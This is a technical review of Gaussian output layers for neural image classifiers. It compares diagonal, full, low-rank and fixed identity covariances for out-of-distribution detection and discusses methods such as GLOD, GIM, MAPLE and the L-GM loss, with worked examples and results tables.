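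This changes which inputs a detector rejects. Accepting 95% of familiar inputs requires a threshold of about 6.0 for the full model and about 7.4 for the diagonal one. Along the line through (1, −1), the full model rejects everything beyond (0.55, −0.55), while the diagonal model accepts points up to (1.92, −1.92), three and a half times as far out.

Rippel and colleagues measured the effect on real images. They used EfficientNet-B4, an image network trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights. For each of 15 categories in MVTec AD, a dataset for finding defects in objects and materials, they fitted one Gaussian to the features of normal images. With features from the seventh of the network's nine levels, AUROC was 82.9% with an identity covariance, 85.1% with a diagonal one and 96.7% with a full one stabilised by shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity.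 Including the variances raised AUROC by 2.2 points, and including the correlations raised it by another 11.6.

They also found that the principal directions with the least variance in normal images were the most useful for spotting anomalies. A diagonal covariance matrix can't represent a low-variance direction that combines several features which each vary widely. However, this task favours full matrices, because defects are often subtle and the network had never been trained to represent these objects.

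There is some evidence that low-variance directions matter in OOD detection too. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reduces the covariance along directions in which familiar features vary little. This makes the distance more sensitive to deviations in those directions, and the paper reports better detection. However, the diagonal detector of Gomes and colleagues had an average TNR95 of 79.5%, compared with 77.0% for a Mahalanobis detector with a shared full matrix, when they tuned both on adversarial images. Their detector also used a different distance and added a score computed from the logits, so it is hard to say what the diagonal covariance contributed.

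### Can the network adapt its features?

One defence of diagonal matrices is that these networks learned their features without a Gaussian layer, while a network trained with the layer can rearrange its features to suit it. In the two-feature example, it could output $u=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ instead. These are uncorrelated, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. The point (1, 1) becomes $(\sqrt2,0)$, with a squared distance of $2/1.9\approx1.05$, and (1, −1) becomes $(0,\sqrt2)$, with a squared distance of $2/0.1=20$. The diagonal model now gives exactly the same distances as the full one.

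If a linear layer produces the features, it can absorb this rotation into its weights. With learned variances, the rotation also improves the likelihood term, because half the log-determinant falls from 0 to −0.83 while the average $\delta$ stays at 1. With a fixed identity covariance, the rotation doesn't improve the likelihood term, because the average $\delta$ depends only on the sum of the variances, which stays at 2.

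The reply is convincing when all classes have the same covariance, and weaker when they differ. If a second class has a correlation of −0.9, the same rotation works for it. But if a third class has uncorrelated features with variances 1.9 and 0.1, the rotation gives both features a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. No linear transformation makes all three covariances diagonal at once, so the network would have to reshape the classes with its nonlinear layers. ReLU is another obstacle. Many networks apply it just before the output layer, as the 100-feature MNIST network of Wan and colleagues does. A rotated feature can be negative, and ReLU would set it to zero.

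It is unclear whether networks adapt in practice. Wan and colleagues plotted two-dimensional MNIST features and found that they "roughly follow" the Gaussian mixture, but did not measure correlations in larger networks. For face recognition, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates features to their principal directions, before computing Mahalanobis distances. This may mean that the 512 features were still correlated, but the evidence is weak because the test compared pairs of new photographs with each other, not with the class means.

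These arguments do not justify fitting diagonal Gaussians to a network already trained with softmax, because softmax training does not favor uncorrelated features. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing the features $z$ by $Az$ and each weight vector $w_c$ by $(A^{-1})^\top w_c$ leaves every class score unchanged. After training, the features are fixed, so the covariance model has to account for any correlations. One could rotate the features with PCA and then use a diagonal matrix, but PCA itself starts from an estimate of the full covariance.

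### Ways to keep the correlations

The simplest alternative is a single full matrix shared by all classes. On CIFAR-100, this matrix would be estimated from 50,000 images instead of 500 per class. Ahuja and colleagues argue for sharing on similar grounds. A shared matrix also takes little computation, because the network can transform the features once so that their covariance becomes the identity, then compute Euclidean distances to all the means.

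But classes can have different shapes, as they did in Ahuja and colleagues' two-digit network and in a four-digit network Ndiour and colleagues trained later. A shared matrix can also be singular, as the rank of 85 shows. *MM++* (2026) uses shrinkage to repair its shared matrices.

Gomes and colleagues mention another fix, the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves out the other directions. An unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only in those directions then looks normal. Ndiour and colleagues tested how informative such directions are by reducing the features with PCA and scoring each input by the part that PCA discards. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as OOD inputs, this score had an AUROC of 96.7% in the outermost layer, against 95.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. One layer further in, its AUROC was only 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing,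 so the discarded part is not reliable as a score on its own.

To keep a full matrix for each class and guarantee that it is valid, a designer can learn its Cholesky factor, a lower triangular matrix $L$ with positive diagonal entries, and define $\Sigma=LL^\top$. Any such $L$ gives a proper covariance. The log-determinant is $2\sum_j\log L_{jj}$, and the squared distance is the squared length of the vector $y$ that solves $Ly=z-\mu$. Because $L$ is triangular, the network can find the entries of $y$ one after another without inverting a matrix. For the correlation of 0.9,

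$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.9&0.436\end{pmatrix}$$

and the point (1, −1) gives $y_1=1$ and $y_2=(-1-0.9)/0.436\approx-4.36$, with a squared length of 20 as before. This prevents the negative eigenvalues of the earlier example, but there are still 131,328 entries per class to learn from 500 images, and the diagonal of $L$ can still shrink towards zero.

A low-rank-plus-diagonal matrix has far fewer entries. It has the form $\Sigma=D+UU^\top$, where $D$ is diagonal with positive entries and $U$ has $d$ rows and a small number $r$ of columns. Each column of $U$ describes one pattern in which many features vary together, and $D$ contains the variance that is left in each feature. The correlation of 0.9 needs only one column, with both entries equal to $\sqrt{0.9}$, and a $D$ with 0.1 for both features. Two standard identities reduce the expensive steps to a matrix of size $r\times r$, $M=I+U^\top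 D^{-1}U$:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=D^{-1}-D^{-1}UM^{-1}U^\top D^{-1},\qquad \log\det\Sigma=\log\det D+\log\det M$$

The table below compares the options for 512 features and 100 classes, with $r=10$. The last column gives the number of multiplications needed to compute all 100 distances for one input, after any factorisation or inversion.

| Covariance | Free entries | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|
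| Diagonal, one per class | 51,200 | 0.1 million |
| Full, shared | 131,328 | 0.2 million |
| Low rank plus diagonal, one per class | 563,200 | 0.6 million |
| Full with Cholesky factor, one per class | 13.1 million | 13 million |

A low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance matrix gives each class its own correlations. With ten columns, it needs about eleven times as many entries as a diagonal matrix and still cannot capture every correlation. The designer has to choose the number of columns, $r$, and set a lower limit on the entries of $D$. Without that limit, a feature that hardly varies in training would dominate the distance, which is also why a diagonal matrix needs a lower limit on its variances.

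## Which networks fix the covariance or leave it out of training?

Instead of learning the covariance matrices, a designer can set them to a constant, usually the identity, and train the features and means around it. Another option is to train with a loss that makes each class compact, then compute the matrices from the finished features. A constant matrix determines the distances in the loss, so it affects every training step. Matrices computed after training affect only the final scores, but they reflect the classes' actual shapes.

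*FOOD* learns the covariance during training, which Amit and colleagues contrast with "some other methods that employ Gaussians". Their only cited example, *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss* (Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan, 2020), fixes the covariance at the identity, but it is a defence against tampered training data, not an OOD detector. The Gaussian isolation machine in *GIM*, also from Amit's group, is a closer comparison because the group tested it on OOD inputs. It computes its covariances after training.

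### Identity covariance

With identity covariances and equally common classes, the class probabilities depend only on the Euclidean distances to the means:

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(-\tfrac12\|z-\mu_c\|^2)}{\sum_k\exp(-\tfrac12\|z-\mu_k\|^2)}$$

The network predicts the class with the nearest mean, and the boundary between two classes is flat and halfway between their means. A softmax layer could give the same probabilities, as it could whenever the classes share a covariance.

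The link between the likelihood term and the center loss now takes one line to prove. For one example of class $y$,

$$-\log\mathcal N(z;\mu_y,I)=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2+\tfrac d2\log2\pi$$

*A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the center loss, which equals the first part summed over the $N$ training examples. The second part sums to the constant $\tfrac{Nd}2\log2\pi$, so the two losses have the same gradients with respect to the features and means.

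This loss is smallest when every example lies exactly on its class mean, so it does not favour features with a variance of 1. In 512 dimensions, samples from a Gaussian with identity covariance have squared distances of around 512 from the mean, but if a network brought the average down to 5, reducing it further would still lower the loss. This shrinkage affects detection if some classes or features shrink more than others, but does no harm if they all shrink equally, because the designer can choose the threshold from the observed scores.

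### Filtering poisoned training data

Yaseen and colleagues set the covariance to the identity matrix "for simplicity" in a defence against clean-label poisoning. In this attack, the attacker adds training images that look correctly labelled to a person but have features typical of another class. A model fine-tuned on these images may make the mistakes the attacker wants. The defence starts from a network trained with the L-GM loss. It computes the likelihood of each new image's features under its labelled class and discards the image if the likelihood is too low.

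They trained a network on the MNIST training images, treated the 10,000 test images as new data, and created 100 poisoned images. Most poisoned images had a low likelihood, and most clean images had a high one. The paper shows this with a histogram and an ROC curve but gives no AUROC. The poisoned images made for the Gaussian network also had visible flaws, which made them easier to notice than those made for a softmax network.

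The evidence beyond MNIST is limited. Yaseen and colleagues present CIFAR-10 as a second demonstration, but they report in an appendix that their CIFAR-10 model had not converged and that they ran out of time to investigate. The MNIST network also appears to have had only two features, so most of the difficulties of estimating a covariance in high dimensions did not arise. Yaseen and colleagues did not try a learned covariance for comparison.

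The filter also uses the label, which an OOD detector doesn't have. A poisoned image has a low likelihood under its labelled class because its features resemble those of another class. An OOD detector that scored the image by its likelihood under the most likely class would treat it as in-distribution.

### Keeping the means at a finite distance

Wan and colleagues (2020) also used the identity matrix for simplicity, but they changed the likelihood term. They meant to replace the 2018 term, which uses the density of the features under their own class, with one that uses the density under the whole mixture, $\tfrac1K\sum_k\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,I)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. They found that maximising this directly has a trivial solution, in which the features collapse to the origin or grow without limit, depending on the weight $\lambda$.

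A simple case shows why. Suppose every example lies exactly on its class mean and all the means are a distance $r$ apart. The cross-entropy is then $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-r^2/2})$. The log of the mixture density contains the same expression, so the total loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\log\bigl(1+(K-1)e^{-r^2/2}\bigr)+\text{constant}$$

No value of $\lambda$ leads to a finite, nonzero separation between the class means. The loss keeps falling as the means move apart if $\lambda$ is below 1, falls as they move together until all the classes coincide if $\lambda$ is above 1, and doesn't depend on the distance if $\lambda$ is exactly 1. The 2018 loss doesn't limit the separation either, because its likelihood term involves only an example's own mean.

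Wan and colleagues instead maximised a lower bound on the mixture likelihood. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so

$$\log\frac1K\sum_k\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,I)\;\ge\;-\frac1{2K}\sum_k\|z-\mu_k\|^2-\frac d2\log2\pi$$

Dropping the constants leaves a penalty equal to the average squared distance from the features to all the class means, including the wrong ones. As the means move apart, this penalty grows with $r^2$ while the benefit to the cross-entropy fades exponentially, so the two balance at a finite distance.

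Using an approximation for the cross-entropy, they find that the best arrangement puts every pair of means equally far apart. In a ResNet-32 trained on ten classes, the measured distances were roughly equal. With ten classes and $\lambda=0.1$, the best distance under their formula is about 2.7. An image exactly on its class mean would then have a probability of only 82% for its own class, so the finite scale lowers confidence somewhat.

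The new penalty also does less to keep each class compact. It equals the squared distance from the features to the average of all the means, plus a term that does not depend on the features. It therefore pulls the features of every image towards the same point, and only the cross-entropy pulls them towards their own class.

The classification results do not show whether the change helped. The error rates for the Gaussian mixture loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are identical to those from 2018, although the likelihood term is different. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so Wan and colleagues probably reused the earlier results. If so, the 2018 networks may already have had identity covariances, a point the first paper left unclear. *Distribution Learning Based on Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also describes the L-GM loss as assuming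 identity covariances.

The 2020 detection results are more informative. Wan and colleagues tested four kinds of adversarial attack on a CIFAR-10 network, with attackers who knew the network but not the defence. AUROC was between 98.6% and 99.3% with the new loss, against 60.2% to 85.4% for a softmax network with the same detection score. The score was a kernel density, which places a small bump at each training example's features and adds up the bumps. A kernel density can fit features of any shape, so the identity covariance was used in training but not in the score. The results are good evidence that shaping the features during training helps detect adversarial attacks, but they do not show that an identity covariance describes the features well, and the tests did not include OOD inputs.

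### Computing the covariance after shaping the features

Amit and colleagues built the Gaussian isolation machine by removing a network's final layer and training the remaining outputs, typically 24 to 64 numbers, with a loss in two parts. One part makes each class compact. It is the average squared distance of a class's outputs from their mean, which is twice the average center loss and equals the sum of the class's variances. The other part separates the classes by adding

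$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|\mu_c-\mu_k\|^2}{2\alpha\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

for each pair of classes, where $\alpha$ is a large constant that stops the penalty from vanishing once the classes are moderately far apart.

Some methods compute a mean and a diagonal covariance for each class from the network's outputs after training. The classifier then scores the classes as a Gaussian output layer does, and the detector rejects inputs whose log-density is below a threshold.

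A second version of the compactness term penalises the variance of the squared distances from the class mean. This pushes the examples of a class towards a thin shell around the mean, while the first version pushes them towards a single point. Neither loss has a Gaussian as its minimum, so the Gaussian is still an approximation to the distribution that training produces.

Computing the covariance after training captures differences between features that the loss ignores. Amit and colleagues also tried a full covariance for each class, which classified better but was much slower. The better classification suggests that the trained outputs were still correlated.

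Accuracy was only slightly lower than the standard network's, if at all. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 network reached 93.5% with one loss and 93.4% with the other, compared with 93.5% for the standard network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures were 92.2% and 93.1%, compared with 93.6%.

The first OOD detection tests held out some classes of a dataset from training. A network trained on ten classes of Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, separated those classes from about 30 unseen ones with 99.8% success. A network trained on three hand gestures separated them from other gestures with about 97.5% success. The paper does not report choosing the thresholds on separate data, so these figures may be optimistic.

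They then compared the method with the largest softmax probability, using VGG13 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages for the five sets of OOD photographs, which come from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and from the scene datasets LSUN and iSUN:

| OOD images | False positives, softmax | False positives, GIM | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 70 | 21 | 85 | 86 |
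| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 57 | 13 | 90 | 92 |
| LSUN, resized | 54 | 17 | 81 | 87 |
| LSUN, cropped | 68 | 18 | 89 | 91 |
| iSUN | 80 | 15 | 76 | 82 |

The false positive rates fall sharply, but AUROC rises by only one to six points. The choice of threshold probably explains much of the difference. Amit and colleagues set each threshold so that the network accepted 97% of its training images, which does not guarantee that it accepts 97% of new ones. They also report a detection error, usually defined as the average of the false positive rate and the share of familiar images rejected. If they used that definition, their figures imply that GIM rejected 10% to 13% of familiar test images, while the softmax detector rejected about 4% in most cases. GIM's lower false positive rates therefore come partly from a stricter threshold, so AUROC is the fairer comparison.

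A covariance computed after training can still be singular, especially if the loss has pushed some variances close to zero. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also fits a Gaussian to each class in a space learned by a network, and adds a multiple of the identity matrix to each covariance to avoid numerical problems.

### Keeping the softmax layer

The network can also keep its softmax layer while another part of the loss shapes the features. Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023) do this in MAPLE, the method they present in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*. They add a triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart. At regular intervals, they also find classes that the network often misclassifies and use a clustering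 algorithm to split them into smaller groups that are closer to Gaussian. Training then continues with each group as its own class.

After training, MAPLE reduces the features with PCA and computes one full covariance matrix shared by all the groups. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, PCA kept only 12 dimensions. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, with these AUROC percentages:

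| Training | Distance after PCA | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Euclidean | 82.9 | 73.4 |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 85.5 | 81.3 |
| Cross-entropy and triplet loss | Mahalanobis | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Cross-entropy, triplet loss and clustering | Mahalanobis | 99.6 | 92.6 |

Replacing the Euclidean distance with the Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC by 7.9 points on CIFAR-100, and adding the triplet loss raised it by another 9.9. On SVHN the gains were 2.6 and 9.0 points. In this experiment, the triplet loss helped more than the covariance. The experiment did not include the Euclidean distance on features trained with the triplet loss, so the covariance may matter less once that loss has made the classes compact.

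The benefit of clustering is less certain. At two other settings, the algorithm split no classes, yet AUROC on CIFAR-100 was still 92.1% and 91.5%. The same runs reached 96.1% and 95.5% on SVHN, so clustering seems to have helped more there.

Class-conditional Gaussianity regularisation is a borderline case because it keeps the softmax layer but learns a covariance. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the softmax weight vector of class $c$ is $w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, where $\mu_c$ is the class mean. The method inverts this relation to define each class mean as $\Sigma w_c$, with $\Sigma$ diagonal, and penalises features that lie far from their class mean. One part of the loss fits $\Sigma$ with the features held constant. Another moves the features with $\Sigma$ held constant, because otherwise the network could shorten the distances by enlarging the variances.

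### What a fixed covariance gains

Fixing the covariance saves parameters, but few if the alternative is a diagonal covariance. More importantly, a covariance fixed to the identity matrix cannot become singular, however little a feature varies.

Fixing the covariance also sets the scale of the feature space. If a network with learned variances shrinks its features, means and standard deviations tenfold, the Mahalanobis distances and class probabilities stay the same. But with 512 features, half the log-determinant of the covariance falls by about 1,179 for every class, and the likelihood term falls by the same amount. The loss therefore has no minimum unless the designer sets a lower limit on the variances. With a fixed identity covariance, shrinking the features and means reduces the Mahalanobis distances between class means, which makes the classes harder to separate and raises the cross-entropy.

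If all classes share a covariance matrix, fixing it at the identity need not make the model less expressive, because a linear layer before the Gaussians can perform the transformation that turns the shared covariance into the identity. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) uses one covariance matrix for all classes and notes that a suitable linear transformation of the Gaussian model's inputs leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

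That method also fixes the class means in advance. Wan and colleagues argue that this is why it works well only on simpler datasets such as MNIST. They were promoting a rival method, which lets the means move during training. Their objection is to the preset means, not the fixed covariance.

### The assumption of equal widths

The main drawback of a fixed identity covariance is that it gives every class the same width. Suppose two equally common classes lie far apart and each has two uncorrelated Gaussian features, with standard deviations of 0.5 in one class and 2 in the other. To accept 95% of familiar inputs by Euclidean distance, a detector must accept everything within about 4.3 of either mean. This includes practically all of the narrow class but only 90% of the wide one. The detector also accepts an unfamiliar input 4 units from the narrow class's mean, which is eight of that class's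 standard deviations away.

If the detector measures distance in units of each class's own spread, it accepts inputs within about 1.2 of the narrow class's mean and 4.9 of the wide one's. It then accepts 95% of each class's members and rejects the unfamiliar input. Training with the identity covariance makes both classes more compact, but the loss does not require them to be equally wide, and a class with more varied pictures may well stay wider.

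Venkataramanan and colleagues argue that methods that force every class into an isotropic Gaussian ignore variation within a class and need someone to tune the variance by hand. They tested MAPLE on photographs of diatoms, microscopic algae whose appearance changes greatly with the viewing angle, so images of one species can form several groups in feature space. Trained on 130 species and tested with 36 unfamiliar ones, MAPLE had an AUROC of 86.4%, compared with 79.8% for the best competing method tested. They did not test an isotropic version on the diatoms, so this result supports only the method as a whole.

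A designer can also relax the assumption by giving each class its own variance, $\Sigma_c=\sigma_c^2I$. *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) does this in its Deep-MCDD method, which gives each class a spherical boundary. *DNN-GDITD* (2024) uses similar spheres for tabular data with unevenly sized classes. The detector can then treat narrow and wide classes differently, although every feature within a class still has the same variance.

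## What changes when the covariance is learned?

Unlike a fixed identity covariance, learned variances can give each class its own spread along each feature. If the features were fixed and the likelihood term were the whole loss, gradient descent would arrive at the sample variances, just as estimating them after training would. In practice the results differ because the cross-entropy also affects the variances and the features keep changing during training.

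### The gradient for one variance

Take a single feature of a single class, and let $v$ be the average of $(z-\mu)^2$ over the class's training examples. The feature adds the following to the average likelihood term, which has the derivative on the right:

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{v}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac1{2\sigma^2}\left(1-\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The derivative is zero only at $\sigma^2=v$. The gradient for the mean is zero when $\mu$ equals the average feature, and $v$ is then the sample variance. If the features are frozen, training on the likelihood term alone therefore slowly approaches the sample mean and variance, which one pass through the data would give exactly.

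The cross-entropy changes how much each example counts. Without the margin, the full loss for an example of class $y$ has the gradients

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma_y^2}=\frac{1-p_y+\lambda}{2\sigma_y^2}\left(1-\frac{(z-\mu_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma_k^2}=-\frac{p_k}{2\sigma_k^2}\left(1-\frac{(z-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right)\quad(k\ne y)$$

An example that the network classifies correctly and confidently has a weight of about $\lambda$ in the variance of its own class, while one that it confidently misclassifies has a weight of about $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the misclassified example counts 101 times as much. The gradient for a wrong class has the opposite sign, so an example more than one standard deviation from the mean of that class makes the class narrower.

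Suppose a class has 500 training images. The network classifies 490 of them confidently, with an average squared deviation of 1 along some feature, and misclassifies the other ten, which have a squared deviation of 9. The sample variance is 1.16. If the probabilities stayed fixed and images of other classes had no effect, the learned variance would settle at 2.5 with $\lambda=0.1$ and at 6.4 with $\lambda=0.01$. The probabilities actually change as the variance grows, so training would end at a different variance, but a few difficult images can still make the learned variance much larger than the sample variance.

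Well-separated classes have the opposite effect. In *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis Revisited*, Tezekbayev, Takhanov and colleagues (2026) drew points from three Gaussians with a shared covariance and fitted the same model to them with cross-entropy alone. The model classified every training point correctly, but its covariance was too small and its means were misplaced. Dividing a shared covariance by ten multiplies the log-odds between equally common classes by ten, which lowers the cross-entropy of every correctly classified point.

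Very different Gaussians can give the same cross-entropy. Two equally common classes with means 0 and 4 and variance 1 have log-odds of $4x-8$. So do two classes with means 1.9 and 2.1 and variance 0.05. If the features cluster around 0 and 4, the second model classifies them just as well as the first, although each cluster's centre is 8.5 standard deviations from the model's mean for that class. Under this model, an unfamiliar input at 2 would have a much higher density than the training data. Tezekbayev and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they placed a small neural network before the Gaussians. Test accuracy was 99.6%, but the learned means lay near the point where the class boundaries meet, away from the clusters. A learned covariance therefore describes the features only if the loss includes a likelihood term.

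### Why a shared covariance adds little

If all classes share a covariance $\Sigma$, a linear layer before the Gaussians can absorb it. Choose a matrix $A$ with $A^\top A=\Sigma^{-1}$. Then

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)=\|Az-A\mu_c\|^2$$

Suppose a linear layer $z=Wh+b$ produces the features, and let $A$ satisfy $A^\top A=\Sigma^{-1}$. Replacing $W$ with $AW$, $b$ with $Ab$ and each mean $\mu_c$ with $A\mu_c$ gives the same distances with an identity covariance. The class probabilities also stay the same, because the log-determinant of $\Sigma$ is the same for every class.

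When each class has its own covariance, one such transformation can turn one class's covariance into the identity, but generally not all of them. With ten classes, 512 features and diagonal matrices, the layer has 5,120 variances. The network could absorb 512 of them, and the other 4,608 describe how the other nine classes differ from that one. Learning a covariance mainly adds the ability to represent these differences.

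The argument is more limited if the network applies ReLU just before the Gaussian layer, because the features then cannot be negative. A plain network can still absorb a shared diagonal covariance by rescaling each feature, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(az)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive number $a$. It cannot absorb the rotation that a full covariance may require. A Gaussian also fits non-negative features badly when they are often close to zero. For example, a Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 places 16% of its probability below zero, where no features can occur.

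Two experiments with shared covariances are consistent with the absorption argument. Both used a small convolutional network that ended in a linear layer with one output fewer than the number of classes. Tezekbayev and colleagues learned the class means, while Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026), in *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, fixed them at equal distances from each other. These are the test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

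| Class means | Shared covariance | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (Tezekbayev and colleagues) | Isotropic | 92.82 | 90.33 | 66.09 |
| | Diagonal | 92.84 | 90.09 | 65.95 |
| | Full | 93.00 | 90.24 | 65.51 |
| Fixed (Bolatov and colleagues) | Isotropic | 93.38 | 90.49 | 65.20 |
| | Diagonal | 93.32 | 90.31 | 65.02 |
| | Full | 93.31 | 89.91 | 59.64 |

A more flexible covariance never raised accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and the full matrix with fixed means lowered it by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100. Bolatov and colleagues suggest that the network can adapt its features to an isotropic covariance, and that the extra parameters may make optimisation or estimation harder. Optimisation seems the more likely problem, since a full matrix for 99 features has only 4,950 free entries and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. The experiments do not show what separate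 covariances would do, and they do not measure out-of-distribution detection.

### Small differences in width

With many features, small differences in width have large effects on the scores. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 512 features and another has 1.1. Half the log-determinant is larger for the wider class by $512\ln1.1$, or about 49 nats (units of natural logarithm), which lowers its score by the same amount before the distance term is included.

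For a typical member of the wide class, the distance term makes up for this. The member's squared distance from its class mean is about 512 in units of the wide class's variance, but 620 in units of the narrow class's variance. Half the difference is 54 nats, which leaves the wide class ahead by 5. The layer can therefore tell two classes apart by their widths even if they have the same mean.

An image exactly at the wide class's mean has no such distance advantage. The model assigns it to the narrow class unless the two means are more than 9.9 units apart. Few images lie that close to a mean if the variances match the features, but the problem can arise if the features become more compact before the variances shrink to match. The log-determinants then dominate the scores, and the model assigns images from the wide class to the narrow one.

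### How the variances collapse

With learned variances, the network can shrink its features, means and standard deviations together without changing the Mahalanobis distances or the cross-entropy. Multiplying them all by a positive number $a$ changes half the log-determinant of every class, and therefore the likelihood term, by $d\log a$, which goes to minus infinity as $a$ approaches zero. With 512 features, each halving of the scale lowers the likelihood term by $512\ln2$, or about 355 nats. Even with a weight of $\lambda=0.01$, this lowers the total loss by about 3.5, while a network that guesses evenly among 100 classes has a cross-entropy of only 4.6. The network can shrink its features by shrinking the weights of its last linear layer, so weight decay encourages the collapse.

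Uniform shrinkage makes training numerically less stable, because the gradient of the likelihood term with respect to a typical feature grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$ as the variances fall. A lower limit on the variances stops this growth, but if the variances of all classes reach the limit, they are all equal and the layer has, in effect, a fixed isotropic covariance.

The features can also contract towards their class means while the means stay where they are. Halving the spread and the standard deviations again gains 355 nats and usually lowers the cross-entropy as well. Bolatov and colleagues point to neural collapse, a related pattern in ordinary softmax networks in which the features of each class converge on the class mean late in training. Such convergence would drive learned variances towards zero. New images of familiar classes may have less compact features than the training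 images, so their Mahalanobis distances would grow, and the detector might reject too many of them.

### Training on the likelihood alone

The cross-entropy does prevent a worse failure, in which classes merge. Tezekbayev and colleagues generated 20,000 training points from three Gaussians. They trained a two-layer network with 32 hidden units, along with the class means and one full shared covariance, on the likelihood alone for 100 epochs. Two of the three classes merged into one cluster, the determinant of the covariance fell to about $3\times10^{-10}$, and test accuracy was only 67.7%.

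Bolatov and colleagues tried to prevent this by computing the means and covariance from each batch of examples and smoothing the estimates over successive batches. They used gradient descent only to train the network. Two classes still merged, the covariance determinant fell to about $10^{-8}$, and test accuracy was 66.6%. Setting the covariance by formula rather than gradient descent makes little difference, because it still shrinks as the features contract.

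Fixing the class means works better. Bolatov and colleagues fixed them at the corners of a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, and learned one variance for all classes and features. On the synthetic data, accuracy rose to 99.4%, although they stopped training after three passes. With a pretrained ResNet-50, the method matched softmax on CIFAR-10, at 96.35% against 96.30%, and was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100, at 80.45% against 80.85%.

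Even with fixed class means, the likelihood has degenerate solutions, so their claim that it has none is too strong. If the network placed every training image exactly on its class mean, the likelihood would grow without limit as the variance shrank. Fixed means only ensure that such a solution separates the classes. In practice, training images that the network cannot fit may keep the variance well above zero.

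Tezekbayev and colleagues let the means move and change the loss instead. They add a penalty proportional to the density of the features under the whole mixture. If $R$ is the penalty at the current scale and $\eta$ its weight, shrinking everything by a factor $a$ changes the loss to

$$d\log a+\eta R\,a^{-d}+\text{constant}$$

The logarithm falls slowly as $a$ approaches zero, while $a^{-d}$ grows fast, so the minimum is at a finite scale, where $a^d=\eta R$. The penalty also pushes the means apart, because the density at an image's features is higher when several classes overlap there. On the three synthetic classes, the penalty raised test accuracy from 67.7% to 99.5%, and the means were close to the centres of their clusters.

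On photographs, the penalised network was more accurate than softmax, scoring 90.33% against 89.07% on CIFAR-10 and 66.09% against 64.67% on CIFAR-100. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-100 of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 26.6 for softmax. These networks had only 9 and 99 features. With 512 features, halving the scale would multiply the penalty by about $10^{154}$, far beyond the range of single-precision numbers, so a designer would probably have to reduce the number of features first.

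### Keeping the variances positive

If the layer stores the variance itself, a gradient step can make it negative. Suppose the variance is $10^{-4}$ and the features have an average squared deviation of $2\times10^{-4}$. The derivative of the likelihood term is then −5,000, so plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 would raise the variance to 5, about 25,000 times the correct value. Optimisers such as RMSprop divide each gradient by its recent typical size, which brings each change closer to the step size. But a change of 0.001 is still ten times the variance, so a downward step of that size would make the variance negative.

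Storing the logarithm avoids both problems. If $\sigma=e^\rho$, the variance is positive for any $\rho$, and the derivative of the likelihood term is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\rho}\left(\rho+\frac{v}{2e^{2\rho}}\right)=1-\frac{v}{\sigma^2}$$

In the example this equals −1, so the same step raises the standard deviation by only 0.1%. The size of the step no longer depends on the scale of the features. Bolatov and colleagues store the logarithm of their shared variance. This keeps the variance positive, but the variance can still collapse because its logarithm can fall without limit. Preventing the collapse still requires a lower limit, a penalty or stopping training early.

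### The training recipes of GLOD and FOOD

GLOD, which Amit and colleagues released in August 2020, stores the variances directly and clips them to keep them positive. Its loss adds two terms to the cross-entropy, each with a weight of 0.01: a likelihood term and an L2 penalty. Amit and colleagues include the penalty because the covariances can grow during training. They train with RMSprop.

The variances could plausibly grow under these conditions, because a network that starts from random weights misclassifies most images at first, and with $\lambda=0.01$ those images dominate the variance gradients. Variances that start too small for the features will also grow. Later, when the network classifies nearly every training image confidently, the cross-entropy has little effect and the likelihood term pushes the variances towards zero. An L2 penalty on the variances also pushes them towards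 zero, so it restrains growth but adds to the collapse. In GLOD, only the clipping and the limited length of training would then stop the variances from shrinking.

GLOD also classified familiar images 3% less accurately on average than an ordinary classifier when trained from scratch. Starting from a trained network reduced the gap to 1%.

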